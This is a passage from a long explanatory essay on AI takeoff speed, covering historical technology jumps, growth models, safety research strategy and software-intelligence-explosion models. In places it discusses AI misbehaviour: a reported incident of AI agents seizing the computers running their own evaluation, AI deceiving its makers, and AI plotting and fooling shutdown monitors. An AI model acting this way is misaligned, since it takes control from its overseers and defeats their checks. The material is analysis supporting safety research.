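| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

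Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar trends. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The pattern of jumps fits Christiano's argument fairly well. The 16 trends that concerned a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two jumps between them, neither large. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun shot higher than anything before it because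 the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and was willing to give up accuracy and payload. Nobody had been competing hard to build either one. Six trends are a small sample, though, and the transatlantic telegraph, which people badly wanted, is a clear exception.

Some famous inventions caused no clear jump in progress. American deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly before penicillin, and the drug produced no clear jump in that trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been worth 10 to 25 years of progress, but the earlier data are poor. The study's two AI trends were also smooth. The best chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend had just two years of earlier data.

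The results also depend on the kind of curve the researchers chose. The growth of British warships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it becomes vertical at a particular date. If ships in general followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a sudden improvement in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay fast rather than return to the old trend.

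### Has the world economy ever taken off fast?

AI Impacts also tested Christiano's definition of takeoff against economic history. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for any doubling of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling at most four times as long.

It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Output also doubled in the 6,000 years before that, which include the beginning of farming, and probably hadn't previously doubled within 24,000 years. At the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

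The Industrial Revolution was gradual by Christiano's definition, because world output had already been doubling quickly enough beforehand. The only two takeoffs on record that count as fast each took at least a thousand years.

Nobody kept accounts in 4000 BC, however, so the early output figures are estimates. AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia, which relies mostly on estimates that the economist J. Bradford DeLong made in 1998. Such estimates can be very simple. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each to get a world output of $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, for 10,000 BC.

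A modest error could change the answer. Suppose output in 4000 BC was 20% higher than estimated, the figures for 10,000 and 3000 BC are right, and growth was steady within each period. The doubling time would then be 4,750 years before 4000 BC and 1,360 years between 4000 and 3000 BC. The second doubling would be 3.5 times as fast as the first instead of six times, and would no longer count as an exception.

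The check could also miss an abrupt change. Roodman's series has no figure between 10,000 and 5000 BC, so output might have surged for a few centuries in that gap without showing up in the data. The check is decent evidence about the past few centuries, where there are more figures, but weak evidence about the invention of farming, the best candidate for a truly abrupt change.

### Two readings of long-run growth

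Economists who look at the whole record agree that growth has become much faster, but they disagree about the pattern of the increase. Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output is the sum of several activities, each growing at its own constant rate. As Roodman (2020) describes the idea in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the faster activities were present from the start but were too small to notice until they caught up with the slower ones.

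An economy's growth can speed up even when each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector of size 1,000 doubles every century and a new one of size 1 doubles every decade. After 50 years, the new sector is about 2% of the total, and the economy is still growing at less than 1% a year. After 150 years, the new sector is 92% of the total, and the economy is growing at more than 6% a year.

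Hanson noticed that each new mode of growth had been faster than the last, and projected that the next would double output in a matter of days. If a new sector doubled every ten days, it could grow from a billionth of the economy to half of it in about ten months. Total output would then double within a year without first doubling over a four-year period, so Hanson's reading of the historical record implies a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

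Roodman instead fitted a single curve to the past 12,000 years, with randomness added for events such as plagues and wars. In his model, the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55, so each time output doubles, growth becomes about 1.46 times as fast and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If later doublings followed this rule, they would take about 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, because it predicts faster growth at today's level of output than the world has had.

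On this curve, takeoff is gradual in Christiano's sense, because a four-year doubling ends about six years before the first doubling that takes less than a year.

Output can't become infinite, and similar forecasts have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. He takes his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries make it look, and thinks it could collapse as well as explode.

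The Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than Roodman's smooth curve of economic output implies, although on his graph it and the agricultural revolution look like what he calls "gentle ripples" on a long climb. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated what came next, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even after he updated the model with the earlier growth. Since 1990, it has been unusually low relative to the model's predictions.

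People can cite this history as evidence that acceleration is normal or that sudden acceleration is rare, and both are true. Growth is many times faster today than in ancient times, so the present rate may not be permanent. But there have been only two or three major accelerations in about 120 centuries. A forecaster predicting at the start of each century that no new one would begin would have been right about 98% of the time, but wrong about the most important changes.

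The choice between these rules depends on what caused the acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, and argues that one theory explains both this and the earlier acceleration. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. A colleague of Roodman's explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population, so it isn't surprising that growth has not sped up since 1880.

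AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of researchers, because a richer economy could build more of it. Growth over the past 10,000 years would then be a better guide to the future than growth over the past 150. We can't tell from historical data whether AI will be able to do researchers' work. On timing, Kokotajlo argues that growth would be an effect of advances in AI, so using output trends to predict those advances is like using the trend in global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

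### Can past technologies tell us about AI?

AI Impacts' sample is obviously biased towards technologies that developed with a jump. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warned that conclusions from its cases may not hold for the many important technologies that developed without one. Correcting for this bias would strengthen the presumption in favour of gradual change.

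But the same data can support very different expectations about AI. Large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which suggests a 1% chance per decade, yet they accounted for 14% of all progress. The 14% figure seems more relevant to AI, because AI may progress more in the next decade than most technologies did in centuries.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits AI poorly. If a capability doubles every six months, a ten-year jump would be a millionfold improvement. A system could be two years ahead of that trend, a sixteenfold improvement, and AI Impacts would not count it as a jump. So the smooth record in chess and image recognition rules out only enormous leaps.

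A smooth trend can also have abrupt practical effects. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached around 1909. Aircraft got steadily faster, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic record until one could fly more than 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, the fastest crossing became about four times faster. Missiles are an even clearer case, because a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. When the first one was ready, the shortest time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

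Grace points out that somebody watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this. For AI, however, nobody knows what level of capability would be equivalent to a rocket being able to cross the Atlantic. A page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, accepts that straight lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. It is hard to know how high a line has to go before something important happens in the world.

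Ceramic superconductors were a large improvement as well as a surprise, which makes them a closer precedent for the sudden takeoff Byrnes expects than the wheeled suitcase or his other examples of ideas that people found late. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the following year. The first ceramic was only modestly above the trend, and it gave a year's warning of the larger jump.

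The largest difference between AI and these precedents is that none of the technologies in the study improved itself. A chess program of the 1990s, for example, couldn't do research on chess programs. Manufacturing capacity also limited how fast inventions could spread. As one commenter on Christiano's post observed, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years but fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a finished AI almost immediately. The study is therefore good evidence about how often human inventors produce sudden advances, including the one that leads to the first human-level AI, but much weaker evidence about the pace of progress once AI does the inventing. The closest historical parallel for that is the world economy, whose output has always helped to produce new ideas, and whose growth accelerated for as long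 as that feedback loop was intact.

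## Why did safety researchers plan for gradual takeoff even when unsure of it?

Researchers can plan for a gradual takeoff without being sure of one, because the choice also depends on where their work would do the most good. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but still gave a fast one about a 30% chance. Several of the reasons people gave for working on gradual scenarios are about what researchers could usefully do in them, and would apply even if both kinds of takeoff were equally likely.

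### The case for preparing for a fast takeoff anyway

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended in an early analysis that technical researchers plan for a fast takeoff instead. They observed that people had argued much more about which takeoff speed was more likely than about which was more desirable. They called a takeoff fast if AI went from near-human ability to far beyond it in months, weeks or days, and slow if this took years or decades.

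Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would probably go better, mainly because people would do more and better safety work during it. Nobody in 2014 knew what form AGI would take, so research on a specific design might prove useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would understand the threat much more clearly, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread as the danger seemed imminent, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Competitors would also have time to catch up with the leader. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many powerful AI projects would be better overall, but they thought the outcome would then depend less on any one system behaving well.

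They advised anyone with influence over how AI develops to push for a slow takeoff. But they advised researchers choosing a technical safety problem to generally assume a fast one, because so few people would have worked on the problem that each extra contribution would count for more.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord used brain-like AI as an example. Safety researchers had argued against building it because it would be hard to understand and control, and in a fast takeoff that argument would hold. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be slow to redesign itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Since a slow takeoff looked so much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that researchers should perhaps prefer brain-like designs. They also worried that drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage somebody to build a system that relied on it.

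### A worked example

Suppose gradual takeoff has an 80% chance and fast takeoff a 20% chance, and a small team must spend the next year preparing for one of them. If takeoff is gradual, having prepared for it lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, because thousands of other people will eventually work on the same problems. The table gives three possibilities for how much preparing for fast takeoff would help. All the numbers are invented.

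| Preparing for a fast takeoff | Fall in risk if takeoff is fast | Expected fall in risk | Expected fall from preparing for a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few others do it, and early work helps a lot | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.08 points |
| Few others do it, but early work helps only slightly | 0.1 points | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |
| Nothing done beforehand would help | 0 | 0 | 0.08 points |

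If early work helps a lot, the team should prepare for fast takeoff even though it is less likely, because a year of its work is worth two and a half times as much there. If early work wouldn't help, the team should spend no time on fast takeoff, however neglected it is. Fast takeoff is a quarter as likely as gradual takeoff, so preparing for it has to help four times as much, which puts the break-even point at a fall of 0.4 points.

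These numbers apply to one small team. If every team followed the same advice, fast takeoff would stop being neglected, so a whole field should usually divide its effort between the two cases.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's recommendation assumes that early work on fast takeoff helps, but their own remark about not knowing what AGI will look like is a reason to doubt this. In a fast takeoff, researchers get almost no time with the dangerous kind of system before it matters, so early work is most needed there but also most likely to address the wrong kind of system. If the decisive algorithm is still undiscovered, as Byrnes expects, researchers can reason about it in general terms but can't run experiments on it. People will therefore find fast takeoff worth preparing for if they think theory can make progress without experiments, and will otherwise prefer to work on existing systems.

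### Working with researchers who come later

Even if thousands of people work on gradual takeoff, they may all overlook the same problems. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained how this changes a safety researcher's job.

In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about AI catastrophe will do most of the research on preventing it. Like scientists in other fields, they can find a technical problem and try to solve it.

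In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems will appear first in weaker commercial systems, and companies will pay a lot of people to fix them. Someone working on safety today should therefore try to predict what those people will miss or handle carelessly, and start there. Shlegeris described this as a "weird collaboration across time" with later researchers, who will be more numerous and will run the powerful systems. Choosing a project becomes partly a question of sociology, because it depends on which problems will be obvious to which people, and when.

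Shlegeris gave the example of "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which answer is right. Another method uses existing AI systems to help people evaluate a new one. He had once thought companies might never invent these methods on their own. By 2022 he expected companies to use simple versions anyway, because the ideas are fairly obvious. By then he thought Christiano and others who developed such methods had mainly worked out how far they could be taken.

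He also admitted that he had sometimes misunderstood colleagues who expected a slow takeoff. Even after he had mostly come to agree with them, he still assumed a fast takeoff when he pictured how AGI would arrive.

This is a good answer to the objection that gradual scenarios will have plenty of researchers anyway. But it only helps if people can predict which problems the companies will neglect, and Shlegeris's change of mind about debate shows how easily they can get this wrong.

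### What people can do in a gradual takeoff

The most common practical argument is that researchers can learn from weaker systems. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*) that a gradual takeoff would let developers correct an AI system while people were using it. He compared this to research on fairness. After people noticed that machine-learning systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers studied the problem extensively while the systems stayed in use.

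Shah also expected AI to fail in survivable ways before it failed in a way that killed everyone. He thought an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause human extinction, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people on a smaller scale. A company or government that ignores a theoretical paper, or even a laboratory demonstration, may pay attention after a warning shot that causes millions of dollars of damage.

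People could still learn the wrong lesson from a warning. They might fix only the visible symptom and put the system back into use, or decide that it failed because it wasn't clever enough and build a cleverer one. Shah expected researchers to find and correct the underlying fault, but he knew that several colleagues would disagree.

At least one incident of the kind Shah had in mind has since occurred. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discuss the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the agents did almost everything they would have done in a takeover attempt, except that they didn't come to see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. The incident supports Shah's prediction that smaller failures would come first, but not necessarily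 his confidence in how people would respond. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's view that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice "when things are starting to go off the rails".

Weaker AI might also do some of the safety work. Shah proposed working out how to make AI safe when it is ten times as intelligent as people, then asking those systems to help with whatever problems came next. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill describing a similar process with more steps. People start with an AI slightly less capable than AGI and make it safe. They then use it to help make AGI safe, use both to help with the next system, and so on. Unaided humans never have to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

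The plan needs AI helpers that are honest and good at research. If an early AI hides or misses a flaw in its successor, every later system may inherit it. The helpers also need to become useful before they become dangerous. Gradual progress makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

A longer period with capable AI could also help people outside the laboratories. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes this point about timelines rather than takeoff speed. If current AI has more time to spread before an intelligence explosion, it could improve how governments make decisions. But it could also spread misinformation and might allow more groups to develop biological weapons. The essay concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms.

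Gradual takeoff also gives more people a chance to affect the outcome. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* explains that whoever builds the first powerful AI in a sudden takeoff has complete control over the process and, if they are competent, can do everything right without lobbying a government. In a slower takeoff, many companies release a stream of new technologies. The essay therefore recommends that people who expect a slow takeoff spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to steer governments and firms.

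Gradual scenarios also seemed easier to describe concretely. Garfinkel had found the classic arguments too abstract, but a writer describing gradual takeoff could start with existing systems and ask what would happen as companies gave them more responsibility.

But this advantage may apply only to the early stages. One reader of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* called fast takeoff a simplifying assumption. He didn't feel equipped to predict the period between AI transforming the world and superintelligence, and assuming a fast takeoff let him skip it. *AI 2027* has since shown that people can describe a fast takeoff month by month.

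These reasons can also weaken the case for working on gradual takeoff. Shah's extremely rough guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even if those most concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra. His main reason was that developers would correct problems as they appeared. If he is right, people can do a lot during a gradual takeoff, but most of them will do it without encouragement from today's safety researchers.

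Self-interest may also have played a part. Experiments on existing models are easier to publish than theories about future ones, and a researcher who talks about gradual change may sound more respectable to machine learning colleagues than one who talks about an AI taking over the world within days. This is conjecture, since researchers who found the practical arguments convincing would have made the same choices.

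### OpenAI's case for starting early

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted people to make a slow takeoff more likely. In 2023 OpenAI put forward a controversial view of how to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and for more powerful systems to follow gradually.

Altman argued that companies would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier in 2023, nearly all in Western countries, and most of their leaders said they took the risks seriously. A decade later there might be many more developers, including some who cared less about safety.

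He also expected that less computing power would be sitting unused if AGI arrived early. If governments banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could use all the extra chips as soon as the ban ended, and AI might improve very abruptly. If developers instead used new chips as they became available, no surplus would build up.

A late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have more time beforehand and just as much during it. So starting early makes sense only if it slows the takeoff, and if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Supporters valued time during takeoff more because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems then, and because governments tend to regulate in response to events that have already happened. Suppose that moving faster now brings AGI six months earlier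 but makes the takeoff three months longer. This helps only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

Critics replied that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If progress speeds up sharply once AI can do AI research, starting earlier only makes the same rapid takeoff happen sooner. They also questioned the point about unused computing power. In 2023 developers could still use many more chips than they did, so an AGI that arrived soon would have had a lot of room to grow quickly.

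The strategy also suited a company that wanted to build AGI quickly. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong or that Altman didn't believe it. The critics' first objection is more serious, because a company that hurries certainly loses some preparation time, while the slower takeoff it hopes for is only a prediction. By November 2026 Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was recommending nearly the opposite, that companies slow down immediately so they could brake later.

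### Is a gradual takeoff safe?

All these plans assume that people can learn enough from weaker AI to handle stronger AI. Yudkowsky disputes this even for a gradual takeoff, and compares the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is young and harmless. But whether it takes a day or ten years to grow up, it will eventually be strong enough to burn the city down, and if their methods fail then, they won't get another attempt.

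Christiano agrees that people have to succeed on the first "critical" try, but he doesn't agree that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* also quotes this remark.

Yudkowsky told the story in reply to Shlegeris and later added numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between AI too weak to take over and AI that could. Careful researchers see early signs of twelve, deliberately produce six more in experiments, and are surprised by the last six. Even if two thirds of their safety methods survive those surprises, the other third fail and everyone dies.

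As another participant objected, that conclusion assumes that every method has to work. Suppose there are three methods, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and they fail independently. If safety requires all three, the chance of disaster is about 70%. If any one is enough, for example because each is a monitor that can trigger a shutdown, the chance is about 4%. The low figure depends heavily on independence, and an AI clever enough to fool one monitor may well fool the others in the same way.

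Shlegeris replied that an AI might start plotting against people when it is much less or much more capable than it needs to be to win. If it starts much earlier, researchers can catch weak systems plotting and test ways to stop them. If it starts only when it is already far more capable than people, they will have had very capable AI on their side for some time. The worst case is that an AI starts plotting at about the same time as it becomes able to succeed. A slower takeoff makes this less likely, because AI then takes longer to cross any given gap in ability. Shlegeris called his arguments plausible rather than robust, but they show that the dragon story alone can't rule out that gradual progress helps.

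#### Small steps

A gradual takeoff may also attract less scrutiny. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others later examined whether particle collisions at CERN could cause a catastrophe. In each case they had a single event to worry about. If AI improves through fifty modest upgrades, none of them may seem to deserve that kind of investigation. Yet if each upgrade carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 39%.

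A record of safe use can also make people careless. Few people check a calculator's arithmetic by hand, and after years without an AI disaster, many would dismiss warnings about the next system as alarmist.

Belief in gradual takeoff could encourage companies to release risky systems. In an online discussion of warning shots, one participant imagined a company called OpenSoft that has built a much larger AI than any before it. Critics warn that the system may already be deceiving its makers. The company answers that progress is gradual and no smaller system has yet caused serious harm, so any problem with this one will be minor. It then releases the system. The other participant, who expected a gradual takeoff, found this scenario quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments in the company's place.

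Gradual progress can still be hard to follow. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it.

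#### Modest leads and rival systems

Smooth progress doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out. In the fastest-growing case of Bostrom's formula, effort rises while difficulty falls. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind the leader, the leader is only 10% more capable after five years but six times as capable after 9.9 years, even though neither project has made a sudden jump and the lead is still six months. Whether that would be enough to dominate the world depends on what the extra ability can do.

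Making an AI safe probably makes it less capable, which is a problem if no project pulls ahead. In a very fast takeoff, the first safe AI would face only human opposition when it tried to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. In a gradual takeoff, it might have to compete with dangerous AIs that companies and governments were already using, and that had sacrificed no capability for safety.

#### Research that takes too long

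Safety research might also take longer than the takeoff. In a reply to Shlegeris's essay, one commenter pointed out that the result is bad if the research takes even one year longer than takeoff, however long takeoff lasts. Hiring more people can't always make up the difference, since some research has to happen in sequence and each experiment may depend on the results of the last.

The findings then have to reach everyone who could build a dangerous system. Acceptance can take months, as with a new mathematical proof, or decades, as with evolution and plate tectonics. In Shah's example, concern about fairness in machine learning spread through the field in roughly five years, but the commenter doubted that researchers had yet agreed on reliable methods like those engineers have for building bridges.

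For this reason the commenter wanted some people to keep trying to solve the central technical problems directly, even if everyone were certain that takeoff would be slow. For example, a proof that current methods will never produce a safe AGI would be far more useful today than in five years.

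## Can steady AI progress turn into a fast takeoff?

Steady progress can turn into a fast takeoff if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Much of the older debate was about whether AI would suddenly jump above its past trend. Since 2023, researchers who model takeoff have asked instead how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, and have tried to supply the numbers that Bostrom's formula lacked.

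### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published one of the first detailed models of AI takeoff in 2023. Its central quantity is "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Davidson estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20% of them. His other inputs were how fast companies increase their spending, how fast chips and software improve, and how much AI speeds up those improvements as it takes over more of the work. His central estimate was that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about three years.

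Suppose that AI able to do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. Takeoff then lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year.

Growth speeds up during takeoff because AI does part of the research. If AI handles 20% of the work in almost no time and people move to the remaining work, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. So even if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate, most of the acceleration comes near the end.

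The three-year figure depends heavily on the compute gap between the two levels of AI, which nobody knew how to measure directly. It also combines quick feedback through software with much slower feedback through chips and investment, two effects that later models usually separate.

### The software loop

Software gets the most attention because a company can put an improved AI to work on its successor almost immediately, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

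The simplest model of this loop makes two assumptions. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed number of chips, and let R be the total research effort put into it so far. The first assumption is that S = R^r, where the exponent r, called the software returns, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. The second is that AI does all the research, so new research effort is added at a rate proportional to S.

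S doubles each time R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing that research is twice as productive after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but twice as much research gets done per month, so the doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. If the times keep shrinking by this factor, infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

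The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Software returns (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a dramatic acceleration. With r = 1.2, software has to become a million times more efficient before the pace of progress rises tenfold, while with r = 1.9 an improvement of about 130 times is enough. If the best possible software were only a thousand times more efficient than the software at the start, the pace would have risen about threefold with r = 1.2, or 26-fold with r = 1.9, by the time software reached that limit.

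The derivation also treats r as constant, although the easiest improvements may be found first. It counts a thousand AI researchers working for one day as equal to one working for a thousand days, though many of the thousand would duplicate each other's work. It assumes that researchers can always run enough experiments and that every improvement takes effect at once. And S measures how efficiently AI runs, so the loop produces more AI labour without necessarily making the AI more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

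### How large are software returns?

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simple version of the test, which is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles their quality. Nobody has run that experiment on a whole company, so researchers compare the past growth rates of software efficiency and research input. The ratio of the first to the second is r, so if both triple every year, r is 1.

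The answer depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates from 1.5 times a year, for the main training stage of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole development process. If research input triples each year, the low estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1.

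*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r, including those by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, and by Erdil and colleagues. The last column applies the formula above to each central estimate.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
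| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

Most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion, but it is a single estimate based on a short, noisy record.

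Forethought has done much of the research on this loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden then simulated the loop with computing power held fixed. Their results depend on r and on how much research speeds up at the moment AI takes it over.

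That initial speed-up matters as much as r does. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles in about seven and a half months. Suppose r is 1.2 and AI takes over the research without changing this pace. Progress then takes a little over five years to become ten times as fast. If AI instead makes research five times faster as soon as it takes over the work, a further tenfold acceleration takes about a year.

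A large initial speed-up is plausible because companies could run so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reaches that level at today's running costs, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays at its current value and that no other bottleneck appears.

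r may not stay there, because the historical figures come from years in which companies hired more people and also bought far more computing power for experiments. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, adding researchers without adding chips would bring lower returns.

### What if AI researchers run out of experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million new researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting, or they might design better experiments and learn more from each one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

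In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model effective research effort with a standard formula, (γK^p + (1 − γ)L^p)^(1/p), where K is the computing power for research, L is research labour, γ is the weight on computing power, and p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, however much more labour AI adds. If σ is 1, it rises about 32-fold. If σ is 2.58, one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, it rises about 330-fold.

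When σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps research effort. Progress can then explode only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that it would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ, 2.58, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as companies do when one input can easily replace the other.

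But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

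The two versions use the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, but lead to opposite conclusions about whether a software explosion is possible. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

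Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. The second version will be too pessimistic if AI gets better at making these predictions, but it may be about right if the important problems appear only in the largest models.

Even a real bottleneck might allow a large burst of progress first. In the example with σ at 0.5, if computing power had a weight of one tenth instead of one half, research effort could rise almost tenfold before the shortage of computing power stopped it. That could be enough to take AI from matching its developers to far surpassing them.

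### Feedback through chips and factories

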